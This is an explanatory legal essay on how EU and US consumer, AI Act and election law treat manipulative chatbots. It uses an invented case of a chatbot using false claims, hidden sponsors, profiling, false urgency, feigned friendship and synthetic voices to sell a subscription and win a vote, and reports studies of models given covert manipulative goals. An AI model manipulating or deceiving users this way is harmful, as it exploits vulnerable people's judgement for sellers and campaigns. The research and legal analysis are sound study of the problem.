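# Where the law draws the line on manipulative AI in commerce and politics

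## Persuasion, manipulation and the laws that apply to them

Manipulative AI influences people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement instead of giving them honest reasons. Much of the concern centres on chatbots, which can hold a long conversation, remember it and adapt to the user. The same chatbot can press people to buy or to vote, but in the European Union and the United States, consumer protection law governs pressure to buy and election law governs pressure to vote. Since 2025 the EU has also banned certain manipulative AI systems in any sector.

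In an invented case, a woman who lives alone talks to a chatbot most evenings for a month. It learns that she sleeps badly, that her father died of a heart attack at 58 and that she worries about the rent. In the fifth week it persuades her to subscribe to a sleep programme for €15 a month. Half a year later, a few days before a parliamentary election, it persuades her to vote for a candidate who promises to save the local hospital. One company runs the chatbot and another supplies its underlying model. The programme's seller pays for the first effort, and the candidate's campaign pays for the second. The chatbot uses the same six techniques both times.

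| Technique | To sell the subscription | To win the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A false factual claim | It says the programme halves the risk of a heart attack, which is untrue. | It says the rival candidate voted to close the hospital, which is untrue. |
| A hidden sponsor | It recommends the programme as its own view and keeps quiet about the seller's money. | It praises the candidate and keeps quiet about the campaign's money. |
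| A message tailored to a personal profile | It picks heart disease as its theme because of what she said about her father. | It picks the emergency ward as its theme for the same reason. |
| False urgency | It says the price goes up at midnight, though the price will stay the same. | It says she must post her ballot tonight, though she has three more days. |
| Simulated friendship or emotional pressure | It says it will lie awake worrying about her if she refuses. | It says it had thought she cared about families like her own. |
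| A synthetic voice or face | It speaks in the warm voice of a nurse who does not exist. | It plays a clip of a well-known local doctor endorsing the candidate, which the doctor never did. |

Some of these techniques also have harmless uses. A good teacher tailors an explanation to the pupil, and a synthetic voice can read a leaflet to a blind person.

Parts of the case already exist. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that place sponsored content in AI conversations or use AI agents to sell to visitors on their websites. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested one model on both politics and products. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had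 a covert goal, and the rest read static cards. The subject was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Depending on the subject, the researchers then invited people to sign a petition or donate, to invest a small bonus, or to give up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The parallel is loose, because signing a petition is a much smaller act than voting and the researchers had made up the funds and supplements.

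The DeepMind team also counted eight manipulative cues in the model's replies, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and used a list of 17 tactics such as flattery and scarcity. Both lists describe what a model says, but legislators have also cared about who pays for a message, what the speaker knows about the listener and whether the voice is real. Those concerns account for half of the table above.

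### Four kinds of influence

*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) identifies rational persuasion, deception and coercion as three forms of influence closely related to manipulation. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) says it is "both important and difficult" to tell manipulation apart from other ways of getting people to act.

Rational persuasion means influencing people with honest reasons and evidence that they can weigh for themselves. The chatbot would be doing this if it described the sleep programme, gave the price, mentioned a free course that covers much of the same material, and said nothing more. Even honest speakers can influence a choice by how they present the facts. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the equivalent death rate first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients more readily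 choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, although philosophers and legislators offer competing definitions. Suppose a chatbot brings up the death of a customer's father just before it mentions a subscription, so that fear settles a question the evidence would have left open. That is manipulation even if everything the chatbot says is true. The customer still has all her options, but the chatbot has changed how she chooses among them, a feature the philosopher Joseph Raz used to distinguish manipulation from coercion. Manipulation need not be secret, at least in ordinary usage, since people who are nagged or guilt-tripped often know exactly what the other person wants. Nor is every appeal to emotion manipulation, since a graphic warning about smoking is not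 obviously manipulative.

Deception means causing a false belief by a statement, an omission or a presentation. The chatbot could tell her, correctly, that nine in ten people who finished the programme slept better, and leave out that most people gave up in the first week. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)

One long study of the field defines deception as aiming to make someone form a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise reports broad agreement that a deceiver must intend the false belief. Consumer law does not always require intent. Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, a practice can mislead "even if the information is factually correct", and a court can stop it without proof that the trader meant any harm. This matters for chatbots because it is much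 easier to find out what a user came to believe than what a language model intended. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a type of manipulation, whereas the law treats it as a separate wrong.

Coercion changes the options themselves, by force or threat. A chatbot that threatened to send her conversations to her landlord unless she renewed the subscription would be coercing her. So would an employer who told staff to vote a certain way or lose their jobs. Milder pressure is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from medical ethics in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in, unconvinced but not quite forced. The three philosophers who devised the example called this manipulation, and a chatbot that professes to be hurt by a cancellation does something similar. The UCPD instead groups coercion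 with harassment and "undue influence" as aggressive practices. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to press a consumer in a way that significantly limits informed choice. The directive's 2005 text does not use the word "manipulation".

### Three bodies of law

Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat private buyers. In the United States, the main federal rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive acts. Its EU counterpart, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), covers what traders do before, during and after a sale. It protects consumers' "transactional decisions", meaning decisions about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or use a product. The European Commission has included the directive in its digital fairness review of EU consumer law.

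The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems across the economy, except those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It sets stricter duties for higher risks and bans the practices in the highest risk category, including harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union leaves existing rules on consumer protection and personal data in force, so several laws can apply to one conversation.

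Election law is the least uniform of the three. It regulates campaign money, requires sponsors to identify themselves on many political advertisements and, in some places, punishes false statements about candidates or about how to vote. The EU's Political Advertising Regulation of 2024 sets common rules on transparency and targeting, but national law still governs most of how elections are run. In the United States, any limit on campaign speech must comply with the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than product advertising.

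Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also requires a company to have a legal basis before it uses what a person has said about her health or her father. Platform law, chiefly the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adds duties for online platforms, including a rule on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

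### Four questions for every rule

Laws this different are easier to compare if the same questions go to each:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. Which techniques does it name?
3. What effect or harm must someone show?
4. Who enforces it, and with what penalty?

Several organisations are usually involved in a chatbot. In the test case they are the model's supplier, the company that runs the chatbot, the seller and the campaign. The UCPD binds traders and anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. The AI Act mainly binds "providers", who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, and "deployers", who use one under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Commission's guidelines divide responsibility between providers and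 deployers according to who is best placed to prevent the harm. Election rules more often bind candidates, parties, sponsors and publishers.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) both bans specific practices and sets general tests for unfair conduct. Its original annex lists 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as making consumers think they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. Other conduct is assessed under the general tests. A list gives traders and regulators certainty, but it becomes outdated. This one can be changed only by revising the directive, and its entry on persistent unwanted sales messages still mentions fax. General tests can cover techniques that the drafters never imagined, but someone has to argue each case.

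The UCPD and the AI Act also require different effects. Under the UCPD's general clause, a practice must, among other things, cause or be likely to cause "material distortion", which means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby leading her to a transactional decision she would not otherwise have taken. The test normally assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, but the directive allows for groups whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them especially vulnerable. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

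A law can target a manipulative technique or its result. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does "process harm", because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate, but does "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does, to that person's cost. In their public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers told it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or won a petition signature. This suggests that more process harm does not always mean more outcome harm, so a regulator cannot safely infer the effect from a count of the cues. However, the study recorded every change of mind, including those that honest arguments produced. Research ethics also kept the team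 from inflicting real harm on participants, so experiments like this one cannot directly show the significant harm that the AI Act requires.

Enforcement varies at least as much as the tests do. The UCPD lets each member state choose between courts and administrative authorities, gives competitors a way to complain or sue, and in its 2005 form required only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act, fines for the banned practices can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. It is less clear who would impose these fines. An Irish bill of February 2026 proposed dividing the banned practices among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority. At about the same time, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had yet announced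 any action over a banned practice. Elections add a problem of timing, because a consumer who wins her case after a year may still get her money back, but a candidate who benefited from manipulation may already have spent that year in parliament.

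## How sales talk and election speech came to be judged by different tests, 1914–2016

The US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police competition between businesses. Section 5 of its founding statute banned "unfair methods of competition", which protected buyers only indirectly. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC order against the seller of an obesity cure because the agency had not shown that competitors suffered. Congress closed that gap in 1938 by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Federal law has no general equivalent for campaigning, and by 2016 the courts had made it very hard for a state to write one. In Europe, the definitions in a consumer directive created a similar difference between the rules for selling and campaigning.

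### Deception and unfairness in American law

In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) condensed its past decisions on deception into three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service.

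Two commissioners dissented, but the test has lasted, and the FTC (2016) repeated it in a statement on disguised advertising. The agency need only show that a practice was likely to fool people, not that it did. It judges the whole advertisement or sales conversation, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. The test does not protect people from every misunderstanding. The 1983 letter quotes an earlier ruling that a seller of "Danish pastry" is not deceiving people just because a few customers think it all comes from Denmark.

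If a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A chatbot that builds its pitch around one woman's dead father targets only her, and the letter gives no guidance on what a reasonable member of a group of one would be like.

Materiality is usually easy to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally treats claims about health, safety or cost the same way. The promise that a sleep programme halves the risk of a heart attack would meet all three elements, as would a false midnight deadline for the price. Sellers may still exaggerate in ways that nobody takes seriously, and they may give opinions if they honestly hold them. That last condition is hard to apply to a language model, because it is far from clear that a model holds any view of its own, even when it presents its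 recommendation of a programme as one.

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. In 1964, while making a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC listed three factors: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury. The FTC (2003) later acknowledged that it had relied so heavily on "public policy" during the 1970s that Congress became alarmed. Its 1980 policy statement made injury the main test and dropped immorality as a separate ground. Congress put the injury test into section 5(n) of the Act in 1994, though the FTC hardly used its unfairness power in that decade.

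*Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes the statute's test for unfairness. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Under the FTC's 1980 statement, a small loss is substantial if enough people suffer it, so a subscription at €15 a month could qualify. It is harder to show that customers could not have avoided the loss, because they can always say no to a chatbot. But the FTC said that some sales techniques stop people from making their own decisions. It cited repairmen who took furnaces apart and would not reassemble them until the owner bought something, and a dance studio whose salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until she signed.

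It also cited the promotion of fake cures to cancer patients, which it called "undue influence" over highly susceptible buyers. But it acknowledged in a footnote that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and limited the agency to "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. Emotional harm alone does not ordinarily count. It is therefore doubtful that the FTC could use its unfairness power against a chatbot that says it lies awake worrying about a customer, unless the agency can show that the pressure caused the customer to lose money.

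### The European directive, article by article

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 is much more detailed. Article 2 defines a trader as any person or company acting for purposes relating to a trade, business, craft or profession. A commercial practice is anything a trader does or says that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". A transactional decision can be a decision to do nothing. The EU's Court of Justice has read the term broadly, holding in 2013 that it covers the decision to enter a shop. By analogy, it might also cover a decision to keep talking to a sales chatbot.

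Article 5 sets out a general ban on practices that fall short of "professional diligence", roughly the care and honesty that people may reasonably expect of a trader in that field, and that materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour or are likely to do so. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the test considers the average member of that group instead. The article's list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness or grief.

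Articles 6 to 9 define the two main kinds of unfair practice. Misleading practices include false statements, deceptive presentation and the omission of information that a consumer needs. To count as aggressive, a practice must significantly impair freedom of choice, whereas the general ban requires only an appreciable effect on informed decisions. Neither kind depends on whether the trader was diligent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a travel agency's misleading statement was unfair even if the agency had taken every care to get it right. On that reasoning, a company whose chatbot invents a health benefit could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly.

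The six techniques from the sleep programme case match these articles, and the list of banned practices in Annex I, unevenly.

| Technique in the sale | Closest provision of the UCPD |
|---|---|
| False claim about heart attacks | Article 6, on the results to expect from a product |
| Hidden payment from the seller | Article 7, on concealed commercial intent; Annex I, point 22, on traders who pose as non-traders |
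| Theme chosen because of her father's death | Article 9, on exploiting a specific misfortune grave enough to impair judgement |
| False midnight price rise | Annex I, point 7, on false time limits |
| Professed worry about her | Articles 8 and 9, on undue influence; Annex I, point 30, covers only pleas that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk |
| Invented nurse | Article 6, on the identity and qualifications of the trader or its agent |

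The false deadline is the easiest to prosecute, since the annex describes it almost exactly. The simulated friendship is the hardest, because undue influence requires a "position of power" over the consumer, and a court would have to decide whether an operator gains that position when a consumer has confided in its chatbot for a month.

None of this normally applies to a party seeking votes. The party is not acting for a trade or profession, a vote does not buy a product, and voting is not a transactional decision. Any one of these reasons would be enough to exclude it. The exclusion depends on what the party is doing, not on its being a political body. In 2013 the Court of Justice treated a German public health insurance fund as a trader when the fund gave its members misleading information, even though it served the public interest. A party that sells mugs or conference tickets is probably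 a trader for those sales.

When a campaign pays a chatbot's operator to carry its political message, the campaign is the customer and the voter buys nothing. But if the operator markets the chatbot to users as an impartial adviser while taking campaign money, it may have misled them about the chatbot itself. Consumer law could then apply to the false promise of impartiality but not to the lie about the candidate.

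American consumer law has the same limits, though it words them differently. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", the 1983 test ties materiality to a product or service, and the FTC confined its 2016 statement to commercial speech that it has authority to regulate. Congress could in principle widen the statute, but the First Amendment makes that much harder than changing a definition would be in Europe.

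### The constitutional rule for advertising

For more than thirty years, American courts treated advertising as unprotected by the First Amendment because of a remark the Supreme Court made in 1942. That changed with *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), in which consumers challenged Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. The Court struck down the ban. It observed that a consumer may care more about prices than about the most urgent political debate of the day, and that the poor, the sick and the old suffered most from not knowing them.

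That ruling put laws against false advertising in doubt, so the justices had to explain why such laws survived. The majority gave two reasons in a footnote. An advertiser usually knows more about its product than anyone else and can check a claim before making it. It also needs advertising to make a profit, so regulation is unlikely to scare it into silence. Justice Potter Stewart added that a newspaper often has to piece together the truth from conflicting sources against a deadline, while a seller does not. Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, had understood the First Amendment to be concerned with public decisions on political and social questions, and he saw no reason to extend it to a person's choice of shampoo.

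Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set out the test for limits on commercial speech. New York had told electric utilities to stop promoting the use of electricity during a fuel shortage, and kept the ban after the shortage eased. The test has four steps:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise it has no protection.
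2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

The utility won because the advertisements were neither false nor unlawful and a narrower rule could have saved energy. For a chatbot, the first step matters most, because the government can ban a misleading sales pitch without defending the ban at the other three steps. But a pitch can also manipulate with true statements. If the chatbot mentions the father's death, describes the programme accurately and relies on fear to make the sale, the seller can argue that nothing was misleading, and a ban would then have to pass all four steps.

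The case also shows that the level of protection depends on the message, not on the speaker. On the same day, the justices held that utilities have full First Amendment protection when they comment directly on public issues. They refused to extend it to sales talk that merely mentions such an issue, since almost any product has some link to health, energy or the environment. A company selling a sleep programme could not claim the protection given to political speech by adding a line about hospital closures.

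### False statements in campaigns

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water board in California, introduced himself at a meeting in 2007 as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never received it, and the Stolen Valor Act made the claim a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act was unconstitutional. Four of the six justices in the majority found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. They warned that a government able to punish this lie could punish lies on endless other subjects, and preferred that people answer lies with the truth. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less strict test and thought that a narrower law might survive, such as one that required proof of specific harm.

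The four justices said their ruling did not protect lies told for money or another material benefit. As Tushnet noted in *U.S. v. Alvarez* (2012), a post on her legal blog, they linked false commercial speech to fraud, although modern advertising law covers much more than deliberate fraud. Under the Central Hudson test, misleading advertising loses protection at the first step whether or not the seller meant to cheat, so the link to fraud is less worrying for consumer law than it sounds.

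Unlike *Alvarez*, the Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) concerned campaign speech. Minnesota had made it a crime to make false statements about the effect of a ballot question in paid advertising or campaign material, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Two groups that campaigned against school-funding measures sued. The federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The court assumed for argument's sake that honest elections were a compelling interest, but still struck down the law.

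The court objected mainly to the procedure. Anybody could file a complaint, including an opponent who wanted to tie up a rival in the last weeks of a campaign. In one Minnesota case, supporters of a school bond challenged seventeen statements in their opponents' material. A judge dismissed fourteen at the outset, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month of hearings. The court also cited figures from Ohio, which had a similar law. Ohio's elections commission found violations in 90 cases between 2001 and 2010. It dismissed 260 for lack of probable cause, 48 after a hearing, and 112 because the complainant withdrew or gave up, typically once the election was over. Many people who had broken no law had to defend themselves in the middle of a campaign, although the low success rate does not prove that the complaints were malicious. According to SCOTUSblog's *Arneson v. 281 Care Committee*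 (2015), the Supreme Court declined to review the Minnesota ruling on 23 March 2015.

The Ohio law fell the next year. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, a group that opposes abortion, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. He complained to the commission, which found probable cause. He then lost the election and dropped the complaint, but the group pressed on with its own lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016) accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in protecting voters "from confusion and undue influence". It found five faults in how the law pursued that interest:

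- The commission might not reach a decision before the vote.
- Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before the first hearing.
- The law covered trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size.
- It covered businesses that merely carried the message, such as a billboard company.
- It harmed campaigns that had done nothing wrong while failing to punish some guilty ones in time.

Courts in Massachusetts and Washington State had already struck down similar laws, and federal judges later drew on this line of cases when they ruled on election deepfakes. The Sixth Circuit left somewhat more room for a better statute than the Eighth did, since its list of faults could almost serve as drafting advice. The FTC's deception test already avoids the third fault by requiring materiality. The Eighth Circuit thought that no tailoring could save Minnesota's law, because rival speakers could correct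 a falsehood without the state's help.

### Election law's own tools

Election law has older ways of protecting voters, most of which do not require an official to rule on a political argument. One of the oldest is the offence of "undue influence", which in British election law has meant force, threats, "spiritual injury" or a fraudulent device that interferes with a person's free vote. In 2015 an election court removed the mayor of Tower Hamlets in London, partly because 101 Muslim clerics had signed a newspaper letter that presented voting for him as a religious duty. Germany's criminal code separates coercing voters from deceiving them. The deception offence covers tricks that make people mark the wrong box, spoil their ballot or miss the vote without meaning to, but not lies about what a candidate stands for. A chatbot that told supporters of one party that voting had already closed would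 fit the German offence far better than one that lied about a hospital.

Britain has also banned false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct since 1895. Phil Woolas, a Labour member of parliament, won his seat by 103 votes in 2010 after his leaflets falsely accused his rival of courting violent extremists. An election court annulled his victory because of the leaflets, but only six months after the vote. The ban does not cover false claims about policy, and speakers have a defence if they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. British courts can therefore punish some false campaign statements, whereas American courts stopped Ohio from enforcing a broader ban.

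Courts can enforce sponsor disclosure rules without deciding whether an advertisement is true. The US Supreme Court upheld federal disclosure rules for campaign money in 1976. In 2010 it upheld requirements to name the sponsor of certain election advertisements, while allowing corporations to spend more on them. It has given more protection to individuals who want to stay anonymous. In 1995 it struck down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets, which the Sixth Circuit recalled had applied even to people who acted alone, had modest means and said nothing false. That precedent would do little to help a campaign that pays a company to praise its candidate to thousands of people in private.

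Some European countries go further and ban paid political advertising on television and radio. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), a campaign group wanted to broadcast a television advertisement showing a girl chained in an animal's cage. British law barred political bodies from buying airtime, whatever their message. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that without the ban, rich groups could buy an unfair share of public debate. It noted that Animal Defenders could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet, and thought online material lacked the simultaneous impact of broadcasting. A chatbot can sway many people without reaching them all at once, so this reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. American courts would almost certainly strike down a ban this wide.

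### More at stake, less protection

Roberts (2013), in *First Amendment and Falsehoods in Campaigns*, read the early rulings as suggesting that partisans in ballot campaigns have a constitutional right to lie, regardless of the effect on elections. It seems odd that the law should protect consumers from deception better than it protects voters. A woman deceived into buying a sleep programme loses €15 a month and can ask for it back, but if enough voters believe a lie, everyone lives under the result for years, including those who didn't believe it.

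In a passage from *Alvarez* that the Eighth Circuit quoted, Breyer granted that a false statement is more likely to change behaviour in politics, but called prosecution there "particularly dangerous" because it could itself swing an election. An official who judges campaign claims may owe the job to the winner, while one who tests health claims about sleep programmes has little to gain from the answer. This danger is the best reason for treating election speech differently from sales talk, and the Ohio figures suggest that it arises in practice even when rivals, rather than officials, start the cases. But the argument applies mainly to disputes over what is true, and is much weaker against requiring campaigns to reveal who is paying for a chatbot.

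The argument that rivals can answer false claims was weaker even in 2014. Minnesota's prosecutors pointed out that a correction may come too late, and the trial judge had added that a small group may be unable to make itself heard against a large one. The Eighth Circuit replied that the statute would not help in those cases either, which may be true but does not show that counterspeech works. Counterspeech works worst against private conversations, because a candidate can answer a leaflet or a television advertisement but cannot know what a chatbot told one voter. Commercial rivals can answer each other too, yet the law still prohibits false advertising.

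How easily a claim can be verified depends more on the claim itself than on whether it is commercial or political. It is easier to check whether a councillor voted to close a hospital than whether a sleep programme prevents heart attacks. But even a claim about a voting record can quickly become disputed. In the Driehaus case, everyone knew how Driehaus had voted but disagreed about what the vote meant.

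The American cases also do not address much of manipulation, such as feigned friendship, profiling or emotional pressure, because they concern false statements. Legislators are still constrained, since the Sixth Circuit read a 2015 Supreme Court ruling to mean that any law aimed at speech on a particular subject, including elections, must pass strict scrutiny. A state that banned manipulative chatbots only in campaigns would probably have to meet that standard, but it could easily ban misleading ones in shops.

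American law has tried stricter rules in one kind of election, the workplace vote on joining a union. In a footnote to the drug-price case, Stewart pointed out that the National Labor Relations Board could annul such a vote because one side had seriously misrepresented the facts, and that the same rule would be plainly unconstitutional in an election for public office. The board reversed itself on the rule twice in five years, then announced in 1982 that it would no longer examine whether campaign statements were true, because workers could recognise propaganda and discount it. It kept an exception for forged documents, which prevent voters from recognising propaganda.

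## Online targeting and dark patterns in campaigns and shops, 2016–2025

The American cases on campaign lies concerned statements that anyone could read or hear. By 2016 campaigns were buying data on millions of voters and showing different messages to different people. Some donation pages later copied tricks from subscription sellers. Regulators in the United States and Britain could do little about the persuasion itself, so they acted against the ways campaigns and their suppliers obtained data and money. The EU later wrote special rules for political targeting, which are now stricter than its rules for targeting shoppers.

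### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, part of the British SCL group of companies, sold voter profiles and targeted advertising to American campaigns. Its chief executive was Alexander Nix. Around the start of 2014, SCL became interested in research at the University of Cambridge that predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they had "liked". It partnered with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there, whose app could still collect data on its users' Facebook friends. Facebook was closing that access to new apps but gave existing ones another year.

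The FTC's opinion *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, written by Commissioner Phillips, describes how the scheme worked. The companies spent more than $500,000 on it, part of it to recruit Americans to take a survey for a few dollars each. The survey app asked participants for access to their Facebook data, and at first half of them refused. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it still collected their Facebook user IDs. Through some 250,000 to 270,000 users, the companies obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. Kogan estimated the friends' personalities from their likes alone and matched the scores to voter records.

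In July 2019 the FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with three deceptions. One was the false promise to the app's users. The other two concerned Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving personal data from the EU to the United States. The company kept claiming to take part after its certification had lapsed, and it claimed to follow the scheme's principles without making a commitment they required. It was bankrupt and never answered the charges, so the commissioners accepted the alleged facts and found against it on all three counts. Their order banned further false claims about privacy but imposed no fine. Kogan and Nix settled separately and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information.

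The false promise fitted the FTC's deception test well. The commissioners presumed that it was material because it was an express claim, and the earlier refusals suggested that it had changed people's minds about sharing data, though not about voting. The charge did not cover the friends, because they had received no promise, nor did it cover the voters who later saw the advertisements. Phillips noted that the complaint did not allege unfairness. An unfairness charge would have required the FTC to show how a well-targeted advertisement injures a voter.

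The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reported the results of its three-year investigation in a letter to Parliament. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine, the maximum under the law at the time. Two Brexit campaigns, Vote Leave and Leave.EU, were fined £40,000 and £15,000 for unsolicited messages. Emma's Diary, a club for new parents, was fined £140,000 for selling members' data that the Labour Party then used. The ICO also prosecuted SCL Elections for defying an order to hand over its data on an American professor.

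Nix received a seven-year ban from running companies. The Insolvency Service, which obtained the ban, said his companies had offered clients bribery stings and campaigns to discourage people from voting. This came closest to a finding about the treatment of voters, but the misconduct was offering these services, and the agency did not have to show that anyone had carried them out.

There is little evidence on whether the targeting worked. ICO staff examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found that SCL had used mostly open-source software and standard techniques. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and SCL's staff had doubts about them. The company's claim to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans looked exaggerated. The ICO suspected that campaigns had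 used some of the Facebook data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not link specific data to any part of a campaign. It found that SCL had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

A former member of the parliamentary committee objected in Byline Times (2020) that the ICO's letter was too narrow. He pointed out that it did not address a recent report that Donald Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting.

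Being able to predict people's personalities also doesn't mean being able to change their votes. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Other researchers objected that Facebook's own software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Neither study tested Cambridge Analytica's work, but together they make its grander claims hard to believe. A law that required proof of changed votes would probably have failed against the company, whereas the FTC only had to show that a statement on a consent screen was false.

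### One ticked box, two settings

Customers who overlook a pre-ticked box for repeat payments sign up for more than they intended. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, traders need express consent for any payment on top of the main price, and consumers who merely failed to untick a box can claim the extra money back. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 applies to online sellers that treat a customer's silence as consent to further charges. They must disclose the terms clearly, obtain informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

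That American statute covers goods and services, so it does not obviously apply to political donations. WinRed, a political committee that processes donations for Republican candidates, used pre-ticked boxes to sign donors up for recurring donations during the 2020 election. According to news reports, donors had to read fine print to learn how to opt out, while text in bold and capitals drew their attention elsewhere. Some ended up overdrawn. Four state attorneys general asked WinRed for documents. It refused and sued, arguing that only federal election law applied to its fundraising.

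In *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023), Judge Benton rejected this argument for the Eighth Circuit. Federal campaign finance law overrides state law on the registration of political committees, the disclosure of their money and the limits on donations, but it leaves states free to punish voting fraud and "similar offenses". Benton remarked that, on WinRed's reading, a committee could demand donations at gunpoint because federal election law does not prohibit assault. He also noted that the Federal Election Commission had once accepted that a city could apply its littering law to campaign flyers, and he thought a law against deception fit that category much better.

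WinRed also argued that Minnesota's law conflicted with federal law or intruded on a field that Congress had occupied. Benton found no conflict, since federal law does not require anyone to deceive donors. On the second argument, the Federal Election Commission had found no violation in two complaints about unwanted recurring donations in 2018, and in 2021 it asked Congress to create rules on consent. WinRed complained that Minnesota was trying to dictate its disclaimers, but the state's law only prohibits misleading people. A clear notice might have made the boxes lawful by preventing confusion.

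The ruling let Minnesota's investigation continue but did not decide whether the boxes had deceived anyone. Judge Bobby Shepherd, writing separately, thought the case premature and worried about how broad the state's demands were, since they included the names of every candidate and committee that had used the boxes. He urged the attorney general to be cautious because political speech and association are at the core of First Amendment protection.

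Still, officials can examine a donation page without deciding who is right about school funding or hospitals, by comparing what the page showed with what the donor paid. If the chatbot in the invented case signed the woman up for monthly donations to the candidate without making this clear, an American state could probably investigate much as it would if the chatbot had sold her a sleep programme. The state would find it much harder to act against the conversation that made her want to donate. In the EU, the UCPD and the Consumer Rights Directive probably would not cover the same box on a party's own website, because the party is not acting as a trader, though national contract law might help the donor.

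### American marketing rules and campaign messages

American politicians largely exempted themselves from the rules on sales calls and marketing email, but not from the rules on robocalls.

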